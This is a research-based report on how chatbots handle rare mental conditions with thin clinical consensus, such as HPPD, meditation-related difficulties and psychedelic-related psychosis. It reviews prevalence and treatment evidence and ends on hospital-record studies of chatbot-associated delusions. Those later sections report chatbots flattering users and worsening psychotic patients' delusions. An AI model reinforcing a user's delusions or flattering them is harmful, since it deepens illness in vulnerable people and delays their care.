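# How conversational AI should handle rare mental conditions with thin clinical consensus

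## Which conditions are these, and why do people take them to chatbots?

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their own minds. Most of their questions concern worry, low mood or relationships, where clinicians can draw on a large body of research. Some concern states that few clinicians ever see, such as visual disturbances that last for months after a dose of LSD, or a crisis that begins on a silent meditation retreat. Clinical consensus on these states is thin because researchers have published few studies, no professional body has agreed a treatment guideline, or clinicians dispute whether the state is a distinct disorder.

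A chatbot can fail such a person by agreeing with a belief that is a symptom of illness, or by describing a strange but harmless experience as illness and frightening someone who was well. Psychiatrists find it hard to tell symptoms from harmless experiences even with the patient in the room.

### The psychiatric terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses some of their grip on what is real, typically with delusions or hallucinations. Someone in psychosis might hear neighbours plotting in an empty flat next door and barricade themselves in. The DSM-5, the leading diagnostic manual for mental disorders, also lists disorganized thought and speech among the symptoms. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that 6% of people have a psychotic experience at some point in their lives. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk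 and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, describe a continuum from fleeting hallucinations and odd preoccupations to distressing delusions held with complete conviction. Schizophrenia and related disorders usually follow a period of milder symptoms in the late teens to mid-twenties. A person's first episode of psychosis, which clinicians call first-episode psychosis, often comes before any diagnosis or treatment.

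A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture or religion does not explain. For example, a man has a delusion if he is certain that a newsreader's tie carries a signal meant for him, and stays certain after learning that the programme was recorded a year ago. Merely wondering whether the tie carries a signal is not a delusion, though it could become one.

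Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, with little need for sleep and often grandiose beliefs. It can also involve psychosis, as it did for WA, a student described in *Hallucinogen Persisting Perception Disorder in a Young Adult Case Report* (Notani, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026). At 20, WA had six days of rising euphoria, ambition and racing thoughts. He felt stronger than usual, slept less, developed bizarre beliefs about his own body, and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

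Depersonalization is a feeling of detachment from oneself, and derealization is a feeling that the world is unreal. A depersonalized person may look at their own hands and feel that they belong to someone else. One participant in *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation*, an interview study of people with difficulties after taking psychedelics, described derealization well, recalling that "reality felt thin or unstable". In both states, the person knows that the detachment or unreality is a feeling. This knowledge distinguishes the two states from psychosis, but it can weaken.

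### Four ways for consensus to be thin

Hallucinogen persisting perception disorder (HPPD) is an accepted diagnosis. The DSM-5 defines it as the return of perceptual symptoms from a drug experience after the drug has worn off, when they cause significant distress or impairment and no other condition explains them. People see trails behind moving objects, halos around lights, or "visual snow", which WA compared to television static. *Characterising the clinical associations of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder* (Butler, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found 25,778 people with the diagnosis in a network of health records covering more than 150 million patients. Earlier clinical studies mostly had fewer than ten patients, and nobody has identified the biological mechanism. *How to Fix a Bad Trip?* (Batool and Morey, 2026), a review of the literature on treatment, found no established guideline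 and only weak evidence for every option.

Meditation-related difficulties are distressing or impairing experiences that begin during or after meditation, such as panic, sleeplessness, the return of painful memories, and feelings of unreality. People who meditate a great deal often have passing discomfort, but it rarely becomes disabling, so clinicians see only the few who do badly. A teacher may consider an experience a normal stage of practice when a doctor would consider it a symptom, and there is no agreed line between the two.

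Spiritual emergency is disputed even as a medical category. The psychiatrist Stanislav Grof and his wife Christina Grof popularized the term in the 1980s for crises with religious or mystical content, which they believed could lead to growth if other people supported the person through them. The DSM-5 does not list it as a disorder, and some clinicians consider the term a euphemism for what is, in many cases, ordinary psychosis.

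Chatbot-associated delusions, the newest of the four conditions, begin, grow or take their content in conversation with a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Buck and Maheux collect cases from news reports, including that of a 29-year-old mother of two who came to believe that ChatGPT could open "interdimensional communication". There was hardly any research behind the label when it spread in the summer of 2025, and Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association spoke of "a lot of anecdotal stories" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Systematic studies have since appeared, but the concept remains unsettled. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, treats it as a proposed construct and points out that people in psychosis have woven the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. On that view,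 the chatbot might be new material for an old illness. It might also be a cause, because it replies to the user, which a radio could not do.

Because of these differences, a chatbot can responsibly name HPPD with some confidence, but it should be doubtful about the cure. Even using the term "spiritual emergency" takes a side in the dispute over what that condition is.

### Why people ask a chatbot

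The most reliable US figures on using AI for mental health come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organization that polled a representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March. Sixteen percent had asked an AI tool about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30, and 30% among people without health insurance compared with 14% among the insured. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports that 35% used AI for mental health support at least once a week, but its online panel of adults aged 18 to 49 does not represent the country.

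Use of chatbots for emotional support rises with distress. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a survey of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3% overall and 47.0% of those in severe distress turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Buck and Maheux gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a screening questionnaire for early psychotic symptoms and asked about their chatbot use. High scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had, though, 22% of high scorers used chatbots several times a day, against 10% of the rest, and high scorers had about three times the odds of regarding the chatbot as a therapist. A high score indicates a raised risk of psychosis, not a diagnosis, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the symptoms lead to heavier use or are made worse by it.

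Speed is the reason people give most often. In the KFF poll, 65% of those who used AI for physical or mental health questions said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Nineteen percent cited being unable to afford a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or no appointment, a share that rose to 38% among users under 30. Cost is a more common reason among people who rely on chatbots for support. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* covers 157 people who used general-purpose AI as one source of mental health support. Of these, 74% gave cost as a motive and 78% gave instant access.

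*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support, some of them through interviews, diaries and group discussions over six months. One participant could not afford $200 for a session, or even a reduced rate from an online therapy company. The paper cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioral health care in the United States in 2025. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews in Britain with 20 people who had conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. One woman in the middle of a family conflict learned that she would wait four months or more for help, and talked to a chatbot because she had no person to talk to.

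Shame keeps others from care they could get. A man in the British study told ChatGPT, which he knew would not judge him, things he had deliberately withheld from his therapist. Several participants in *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation* found that the stigma around psychedelics got in the way of professional help. Some people have tried doctors and felt disbelieved. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's Raynes and Maese report that 21% of recent users of AI health information turned to it because a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

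People who suspect they are losing touch with reality may also avoid doctors because they fear being hospitalized against their will, but there is little evidence on how common this motive is. KFF's published reasons do not include it, and Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or drug-induced psychosis, who are the most likely to have been in a psychiatric ward. Most of what researchers know about motives comes from people with anxiety and depression.

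People with rare conditions may also see a clinician who has never heard of the problem. Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *An Underexplored Frontier* that patients with rare diseases often pass through many clinicians who know little about their condition. HPPD fits that pattern. Batool and Morey attribute difficulties in diagnosing it partly to poor understanding within psychiatry, and in WA's case HPPD was not considered early on because two doses of LSD seemed too few to cause it. *Coming back together*, a survey of people with extended difficulties after psychedelics, found that some had spent months or years looking for information or advice. A chatbot that replies immediately and in detail is an obvious thing for someone in that position to try.

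Many people never decide to consult a chatbot about their mental health. Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants began with emails, coursework or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. In an American Psychological Association survey, 77% of psychologists reported that their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. But patients do not always mention it, so their clinicians may not notice. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) surveyed 349 Belgian users. Of the 42 students among them who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. In the KFF poll, only 42% of people who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a mental health professional, so the others may have had no answer except the chatbot's.

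### What a chatbot has to go on

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words follow which. The model writes a reply by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next fragment of a word and selecting one. Further training shapes the tone and content of the replies, and many chatbots can also search the web or draw on earlier conversations, but they cannot examine the user. WA's doctors had blood tests that showed muscle breakdown and low potassium, possibly from synthetic marijuana. They knew that his mother had been in hospital at 19 with a brief psychotic episode. They saw his thinking clear on medication while the visual snow stayed, and they settled on HPPD only after repeated examinations over a long period. A chatbot in an ordinary text conversation cannot see that a user has not washed or slept, call the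 family or order a drug test. It depends on what the user chooses to type or upload, and a person who is becoming manic may not mention lost sleep because they do not miss it.

### An invented user

Suppose a 23-year-old named Daniel writes to a chatbot at three in the morning. Six weeks ago he took LSD at a meditation retreat. Since then he has seen fine static over everything, worst on white walls, and the world has felt unreal, like a film set. He sleeps about four hours a night. Lately he has started to think that the trails he sees behind moving objects carry messages. He asks whether he has HPPD.

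Daniel may have HPPD. The static and the trails fit it, and the unreality could come from the drug, the retreat, lack of sleep or fear. The four hours of sleep might be insomnia, which would leave him exhausted, or the start of mania, in which case he might feel great. His suspicion about the messages is the most worrying detail. It has only just begun, and a suspicion he can still question is not a delusion, but he is at the age when psychotic disorders tend to appear. More than one of these explanations could be true. WA, whose story resembles Daniel's, turned out to have both bipolar disorder with psychosis and HPPD.

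A chatbot that answers Daniel has three tasks. It has to give him accurate information, including how little anyone knows about treatment. It must not reinforce the belief that the trails mean something. And it has to refer him in time to a human service that suits his need and its urgency. Doing one of these well can undermine another. An accurate, soothing page about HPPD gives Daniel a name for the static and a reason to put off seeing anyone about the messages. If the reply is only an emergency number, he may close the window and keep reading the trails alone.

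## What does clinical research show about these conditions?

An accurate answer to Daniel would draw on research into HPPD, difficulties after meditation, depersonalization-derealization disorder, and psychosis after psychedelic use. He would want to know how common each one is, what causes it, how long it lasts, and whether anything treats it. Researchers have studied all four, mostly in small samples, and published rates for a single condition can differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of that difference arises because researchers asked different groups of people and counted different things.

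### HPPD

Clinicians often divide HPPD into two types. In type I, the flashback type, some part of the drug experience returns for seconds or minutes, and some people enjoy it. Type II is a more or less constant disturbance of vision that varies in intensity over months or years and usually distresses the person. Daniel's static would belong to type II, if it is HPPD at all. The DSM-5 does not make this distinction, and specialists still debate it, according to Martinotti, Santacroce and colleagues' 2018 review of the original studies, *Hallucinogen Persisting Perception Disorder*.

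The DSM-5 puts the prevalence of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder (HPPD) at 4.2% among people who use hallucinogens. *Adverse effects of psychedelics*, a review, traces that figure to one online questionnaire and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 50,000. Zhou, de Wied and colleagues (2025) used a better design in *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, recruiting 654 people before they took a psychedelic. Four weeks after the trip, 212 of them responded, and 68 of those (32.1%) reported at least one visual after-effect from the HPPD list, most often intensified colours or afterimages. Only two people found the effects distressing or impairing, which the diagnosis requires. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of users develop HPPD and that the DSM-5 figure is at least four times too high.

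They are probably right about the direction, but two cases in 212 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 3.4%. Two thirds of the sample had dropped out, and nobody had asked participants beforehand whether they already saw such things. *The “Endless Trip” among the NPS Users* describes a web survey that provides some support. In that survey, 10% of hallucinogen users had lasting changes in perception that they could live with, and 1% had changes that "drove them mad".

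Supervised trials also suggest a low rate. *Flashback phenomena after administration of LSD and psilocybin in controlled studies* (Müller, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials in Basel with 142 healthy volunteers. Thirteen had flashbacks, nearly all lasting seconds or minutes, and none met the criteria for HPPD. If the DSM-5 figure of 4.2% applied to these volunteers, the chance of seeing no cases among 142 would be about 0.2% (0.958^142). At a rate of 1%, it would be about 24% (0.99^142). So the trials are strong evidence against the DSM-5 figure for people like these volunteers, but they included too few people to distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. The volunteers were also a low-risk group, at least 25 years old and with no history of major psychiatric disorder, whereas Zhou and colleagues found after-effects more likely in younger people and in people with a psychiatric history.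 The best estimate for now is that around 1% of users, perhaps fewer, develop HPPD.

Specialists disagree about the cause. Martinotti and colleagues describe the main biological hypothesis, that LSD disables or destroys nerve cells that normally filter out irrelevant visual signals, leaving the visual system overactive. Butler and colleagues note that later research disputes nerve damage, and they instead propose a cycle of attention and fear. Healthy people also see floaters, afterimages and faint flicker. In their account, someone who has taken LSD may notice these effects, fear that the drug has harmed their brain, and start checking for them. The checking makes the effects more prominent, which adds to the fear.

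The evidence for this loop is indirect. In the health records that Butler and colleagues searched, psychedelic users with an earlier anxiety disorder were about 1.5 times as likely as other users to be diagnosed with HPPD later. That fits the loop, but anxious people may also be more likely to report visual symptoms to doctors. The average age at diagnosis in these records was 40, whereas symptoms began at an average age of 24 in the 24 published cases collected in *Hallucinogenic Persisting Perception Disorder*. Either people wait many years for a diagnosis, or the patients given the billing code differ from those in the case literature.

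Some researchers doubt that the drug is responsible at all. *Psychedelics and Mental Health*, a population study, found no link between psychedelic use and seeing things that others could not see. It also cites interviews with 120 adults who reported persistent visual symptoms. Only 5% of them had ever used LSD, compared with more than 10% of American adults. The interviews are the better evidence, because a person with visual snow knows that the static is not in the room and might well answer no when asked about seeing things that others cannot.

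The course of flashbacks and HPPD varies widely. In *Adverse psychiatric effects of psychedelic drugs*, Yildirim, Sahin and colleagues (2024) collected 29 published cases. Seven began after a single dose. Of the 23 cases with enough information, 15 resolved within a year after the person stopped taking psychedelics, with or without treatment, while a few lasted more than 20 years. Doctors tend to write up unusual patients, so the outlook for a typical person is probably better than these cases suggest.

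For treatment, Batool and Morey found 111 articles published up to December 2025 and kept 34. The main results were these:

- Nine studies favoured clonidine, a blood-pressure drug that damps the body's adrenaline system, or a benzodiazepine sedative such as clonazepam. These drugs target distress and anxiety.
- Five case reports described better vision on anti-epileptic drugs, particularly lamotrigine.
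- Five studies of antipsychotics found a poor response and worse visual symptoms, though two patients improved on an antipsychotic combined with an antidepressant.
- Two patients improved after electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain, one for at least four weeks and the other for at least four months.

Batool and Morey recommend more research on brain stimulation because of its "safety and efficacy", which is more than two patients can establish.

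Counting studies also makes the drug evidence look stronger than it is. Martinotti and colleagues describe a clonazepam trial with 16 patients and a clonidine trial with eight, two of whom dropped out. Both were open trials, in which patients and doctors knew the treatment. Most of the patients improved, and in the clonazepam trial the improvement lasted through six months of follow-up after patients stopped the drug. But if more than half of cases clear up within a year anyway, a trial without a placebo group cannot show how much of the improvement the drug produced.

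Some people with HPPD also have psychosis, so the finding on antipsychotics needs careful interpretation. Martinotti and colleagues found a more mixed record than Batool and Morey did: low doses of older antipsychotics helped some patients, while risperidone, a newer one, often made the visual disturbances worse. The case of WA, the student with bipolar disorder, shows why psychosis and visual symptoms need separate treatment. Notani and colleagues report that the antipsychotic olanzapine ended his psychosis but didn't change the visual snow. Lamotrigine gave him a rash. Clonazepam reduced the snow briefly each evening, but the snow got worse when his doctors withdrew the drug. Clonidine helped at first, but he stopped taking it because it made him too drowsy. No drug removed the visual symptoms, yet by early 2025 he had largely come to terms with them and was working as a firefighter. Five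 studies reporting worse visual symptoms are not a good reason for someone in psychosis to refuse an antipsychotic, although WA's case doesn't prove that these drugs are harmless in HPPD.

### Meditation-related difficulties

There is no diagnosis to count here, so each research team has to decide what counts as a difficulty. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues (2021) asked 1,370 regular meditators whether they had ever had "any particularly unpleasant experiences" that they thought meditation might have caused. Twenty-two percent said yes. They rated the severity on a five-point scale, from a mild effect without consequences to one that threatened life or required a hospital stay. Pauly and colleagues classed everything from the second point up as an adverse effect, which 13% of all respondents reported.

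Their abstract gives that 13% a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 5%, which cannot be right because it does not contain the estimate, and a chatbot that relies on the abstract will repeat the mistake. The counts in the full text support the 13%. Of 1,370 people, 120 had moderate effects, 43 severe, 12 very severe and 3 extremely severe, for a total of 178. The interval should therefore run from about 11% to 15%. The printed interval would fit the 58 people whose effects were severe or worse (4.2% of the sample), so it may belong to them, though this is not stated in the paper.

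Other papers give quite different figures. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 31% to 58% for intense and unpleasant experiences, depending on the questionnaire. *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees’ Experiences (MTTE)* (Jönhagen, Wood and colleagues, 2024) cites two estimates that count only lasting harm.

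| What the researchers counted | Among whom | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any particularly unpleasant experience | 1,370 regular meditators | 22% | Pauly and colleagues |
| An effect of moderate severity or worse | The same 1,370 | 13% | Pauly and colleagues |
| Lasting consequences or worse | The same 1,370 | 1.1% | Pauly and colleagues |
| An intense and unpleasant experience | Meditation practitioners | 31–58% | Ofori Ward and colleagues |
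| Impaired daily functioning | Meditation practitioners | About 9% | Ofori Ward and colleagues |
| Bad effects lasting over a month | Meditators in a US population survey | 10.4% | Jönhagen and colleagues |
| Lasting bad effects | People taking variants of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy | 6–14% | Jönhagen and colleagues |

The wording of the question accounts for much of the spread. A single general question works only if people remember an episode and consider it harmful, and Pauly and colleagues cite evidence that open questions miss nearly 70% of adverse effects. Clinical trials of mindfulness miss even more when staff wait for participants to complain. According to Jönhagen and colleagues, such passive monitoring can understate the true frequency more than twentyfold.

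Sampling also affects these estimates, though it is hard to say in which direction. Of the 11,143 people who opened Pauly and colleagues' survey, 15.8% finished it. People who had bad experiences may have been more willing to finish, but the survey included only people who still meditated at least once a week, and the people meditation harmed most may have quit. If Daniel asked how risky meditation is, a fair reply would be that perhaps one meditator in ten reports some impairment or lasting trouble, that many more have unpleasant moments, and that severe harm seems to be uncommon.

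*The varieties of contemplative experience* reports interviews with Western Buddhists whose difficulties with meditation typically lasted one to three years. Seventy-three percent had moderate to severe impairment in at least one area of life, and 17% had needed a stay in hospital. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* explains that the researchers chose the 60 interviewees because meditation had gone wrong for them, so these rates don't apply to meditators in general. More than half of the 60 were meditation teachers, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the difficulties.

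Retreats come up repeatedly as a suspected cause. For 72% of those 60 people, the trouble began during or soon after a retreat. In Pauly and colleagues' survey, people who had been on a retreat had nearly twice the odds of an unpleasant experience, although their experiences were no more severe than other people's. Retreats combine long hours of practice with silence, few distractions and short sleep. But some people may go on retreat because their practice has become difficult and they want guidance. Having a mental disorder before taking up meditation raised the odds of an unpleasant experience by 63%.

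A case from Nepal shows how hard it is to separate the effects of meditation from those of other retreat conditions. In *Meditation-Induced Psychosis*, Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma (2021) describe a man who became psychotic after ten days of intensive Vipassana meditation, recovered within a month on medication, and stayed well for nine years. He then joined a 20-day retreat, thinking it was safe after so long. He meditated for about 18 hours a day, ate once a day and slept four or five hours a night. On the sixteenth day he began saying that people were watching him and meant to harm him. At home he heard voices and accused his family of poisoning his food. A second episode under the same conditions makes coincidence less likely, but sleep loss, fasting and isolation were also present each time. Joshi and colleagues rate the causal link only as "possible".

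Researchers also disagree about the milder experiences. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* describes the two positions. Some think studies badly under-detect the harm meditation causes. Others think most of what people report is ordinary stress they would have felt without meditating. Surveys of meditators cannot settle this because they have no comparison group of non-meditators.

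Treatment is the least studied aspect of these conditions. None of the surveys and interview studies above tested a treatment. The man in Nepal recovered in hospital on risperidone, with a short course of clonazepam, and his doctors advised him to stop meditating. That is the standard approach to psychosis, and it offers little guidance for treating someone who has panic attacks or feelings of unreality after a retreat.

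### Depersonalization-derealization disorder

Many people feel detached or unreal for a short time when they are exhausted or frightened. Under the DSM-5, these feelings count as a disorder when they persist or recur and cause significant distress or impairment. A drug can trigger them, and the diagnosis may still apply if they continue long after the drug has left the body.

Depersonalisation-derealisation disorder is far more common than HPPD. In *Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Depersonalisation Derealisation Disorder (CBT-f-DDD)*, McRedmond, Gafoor and colleagues (2024) put its prevalence at about 1% of the whole population, whereas the 1% estimate for HPPD applies only to people who take psychedelics. They call the disorder "chronically under-researched" and say that clinicians under-diagnose it as a result. Clinical consensus can therefore be thin even for a fairly common condition.

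The cause is not well understood. Depersonalization and derealization also occur within many other conditions, and *Depersonalisation-derealisation as a transdiagnostic treatment target* (Černis, Antonović and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that they help to produce or maintain anxiety, depression and psychosis. If they do, treating the unreality might also relieve the other problem, but if they are mostly a by-product, clinicians would do better to treat the anxiety or depression first. The question is still open, so someone like Daniel may find that a doctor sees his unreality as the main complaint or as a sign of something else.

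According to the DSM-5, the condition typically starts in adolescence and often persists. It can last a very long time when it follows drug use. Yildirim and colleagues found one published case in which depersonalization and derealization began a week after the last of six to eight doses of LSD, when the patient was 18, and continued for 20 years. Medication did little for him. Since this was the only such case that met their criteria, it provides almost no evidence of what usually happens.

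Reviews of treatment appear to contradict one another. In *Evidence-based treatment for Depersonalisation-derealisation Disorder (DPRD)*, Somer, Amos-Williams and Stein (2013) searched for randomized trials of any treatment published between 1980 and 2012. *Verbal Abuse, Depersonalization, and the Innate Alarm and Defensive Systems*, a later paper, reports that they found no evidence that medication or psychological treatments are effective. Eleven years after the 2013 review, McRedmond and colleagues wrote that systematic reviews had found one treatment with a significant clinical effect, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). This talking treatment works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going.

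The difference is smaller than it looks. Somer and colleagues included only randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance, and McRedmond and colleagues acknowledge that the studies of CBT had small samples. McRedmond and colleagues are themselves running a feasibility trial to find out whether a full trial is practical, so even a good result would not show that CBT works. CBT is the best-supported option for now, but the evidence for it is weak.

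Researchers have tried other treatments on a smaller scale. The review *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* lists studies of common antidepressants called SSRIs and of exercises that deliberately bring on the feeling of unreality, as well as one series of patients who received magnetic brain stimulation after medication had failed. *Verbal Abuse, Depersonalization, and the Innate Alarm and Defensive Systems* describes a single young patient who improved over 18 months of a newer psychotherapy called Deep Brain Reorienting. Much else could have changed in his life during that time, and there was no comparison patient.

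### Psychosis after psychedelic use

Psychedelics can produce perceptual changes and strange or paranoid ideas in almost anyone while the drug is active. The medical concern is symptoms that persist after it wears off. Sabé, Sulstarova and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis*, used 48 hours as the cutoff. They reviewed 131 publications on LSD, psilocybin, mescaline, DMT and MDMA, dating back to 1947, and judged most of the studies to be of low quality. They could include only nine studies in their meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results.

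The pooled rate of psychosis was 0.002% in population studies, 0.2% in uncontrolled trials and 0.6% in randomized trials. The rates were higher in trials even though modern trials exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis. This is probably because trial staff watch every participant closely and record symptoms that last for days, while population studies mostly include people who become ill enough to enter a medical record. Anyone quoting a rate should therefore say which kind of study it comes from, since the highest rate is 300 times the lowest.

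The risk is higher for people who already have schizophrenia. In uncontrolled trials that included them, 3.8% developed long-lasting psychotic symptoms. Much of this evidence comes from experiments in the late 1940s and 1950s, in which doctors gave LSD to small groups of patients, often six to thirty people. Several of those doctors saw no lasting worsening. Psychiatrists then, especially in the United States, diagnosed schizophrenia more loosely than they do now, so some of these patients might not receive the diagnosis today. Sabé and colleagues conclude that schizophrenia might not need to exclude people from clinical trials, but they recommend caution until there is better research. Their suggestion concerns patients under medical supervision and has little bearing on someone with schizophrenia who is considering taking LSD at home.

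Sabé and colleagues found that 13.1% of people with psychedelic-induced psychosis later developed schizophrenia. An earlier meta-analysis, which they discuss, put the figure at 26% for hallucinogens, but it included only three studies, and the most heavily weighted one was of PCP users. PCP works differently from LSD, and Sabé and colleagues excluded it. Both figures suggest that most people who have such an episode do not develop schizophrenia, but a risk of about one in eight is high enough to justify careful follow-up.

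The episodes described in case reports vary widely. Yildirim and colleagues searched for patients with no earlier major mental illness and no recent use of drugs other than psychedelics, cannabis and alcohol. They found 17 with a psychosis of the schizophrenia type, five of whom had taken a psychedelic only once. Where the reports gave a duration, it ranged from a few days to six months or more. Eleven of the 17 recovered fully or nearly so, three improved, two did not, and one died by suicide while ill. Yildirim and colleagues point out that 17 is a small number, given the common belief that LSD drives people mad. However, the count can't establish how common these psychoses are, because most psychiatrists who treat such a patient never publish the case, and the strict criteria excluded many published cases.

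Yildirim and colleagues also found 17 patients with depression, mania or both. *Hospital-based care for hallucinogens and risk of mania and bipolar disorder*, a study of 9.3 million people in Ontario, suggests that mania deserves more attention than it gets. Of these people, 7,285 had an emergency visit or a hospital stay involving hallucinogens. Within three years, 1.43% of them needed urgent care for a first recorded episode of mania, compared with 0.06% of people of the same age and sex. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as income, other drug use and earlier mental health care, the 25-fold difference fell to about sixfold.

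A family history of bipolar disorder or early mania, which makes people more inclined to take risks, could account for some of what remains. WA took LSD twice around the time his mania was beginning, so the drug may have triggered his illness or worsened one that had already started, or taking it may have been an early sign. The Ontario figures are also for people who ended up in hospital after taking a hallucinogen, and the risk is probably much lower for users who never needed medical help.

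The evidence from ordinary users is more reassuring. In Zhou and colleagues' study, delusional ideas became less common on average in the month after a trip, although they increased in just under a quarter of participants. *Psychedelics and Mental Health* found no association between psychedelic use and psychosis in the general population. However, a few people can do very badly even when the average outcome is good, and someone having a psychotic episode is unlikely to keep filling in an online questionnaire.

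Neither Sabé and colleagues nor Yildirim and colleagues aimed to compare treatments. In practice, doctors treat a psychosis that outlasts the drug much like any other psychosis. WA's doctors, for example, used olanzapine.

### Shared weaknesses of the evidence

All four literatures rely on case reports, which include only what their authors thought to ask about. Among Yildirim and colleagues' 29 flashback cases, 11 mentioned no psychiatric symptoms, including three from an eye journal. Those patients may have been mentally well, or nobody may have asked them about psychiatric symptoms.

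Larger samples are often self-selected, and their percentages are easy to misread. In *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation*, 16% of participants reported depersonalization and 12% reported visual distortions or hallucinations. In *Difficulties following naturalistic psychedelic use and associations with adverse childhood experiences*, 17.4% described perceptual disturbances, which for many cleared up within days. Both studies sampled people who had already had difficulties after taking a psychedelic, so the risk for everyone who takes one is lower, but neither study can be used to estimate it.

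The diagnoses also overlap. Butler and colleagues note that people report derealization and visual symptoms like those of HPPD after meditation and after taking ordinary antidepressants. They cite an estimate that 3.7% of people in Britain have visual snow syndrome, which can develop without drug use. A person's diagnosis may depend on what they did before the symptoms began and which specialist they saw.

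Researchers try to avoid the overlap by selecting people whose symptoms have only one possible cause, which excludes people like Daniel. Müller and colleagues' trials would have excluded him because he is under 25. *The varieties of contemplative experience* included only people whose difficulties had no other plausible explanation, so his LSD use would have ruled him out. The best estimates for each condition come largely from people with simpler histories than his.

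Controlled trials could separate some of these causes, but they are few, and most are too small to detect rare harms. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* makes this point about long-term follow-up after supervised psychedelic treatment. A trial would need about 3,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in a thousand. For meditation, Ofori Ward and colleagues are recruiting 600 beginners and will ask them about adverse effects every month for a year, which should reduce problems with memory and self-selection. They expect to publish their results in January 2028.

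## How often do chatbots worsen delusions, and in whom?

The clinical evidence on chatbot-associated delusions comes mainly from two searches of hospital records and a few detailed case reports. OpenAI has also estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania.

### The Vanderbilt records

The most informative count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined records from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to April 2026, when 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre. The researchers searched the progress notes for words related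 to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

The raters judged that 28 of the 73 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The raters agreed on 86% of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest.

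Of the 28 patients who got worse, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless (18%) and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI (29%). The groups are small, so the true share among patients who got worse could plausibly range from about 42% to 76%. But if that share were really the same among the harmless users, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand.

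Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but what doctors choose to write down may have widened the gap. A doctor who meets a psychotic patient for the first time asks the family what has changed, and may hear about nights spent on ChatGPT. A patient of many years is more likely to mention a recipe search, which the doctor is unlikely to record.

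Most people with a first episode of psychosis had already received psychiatric care. Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Most of the cases (24) date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But by then far more people were using chatbots, and more clinicians had heard of the problem. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study design cannot show that the model was responsible.

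The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre. The rate among people with psychosis is higher, because most of the 215,712 had no psychotic disorder and could not have qualified. The paper does not report how many had one. If 5% did, the rate among them would be about 0.26%, 20 times as high.

### Why records undercount

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an earlier, similar search by researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the researchers judged that chatbot use might have done harm. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in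 six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

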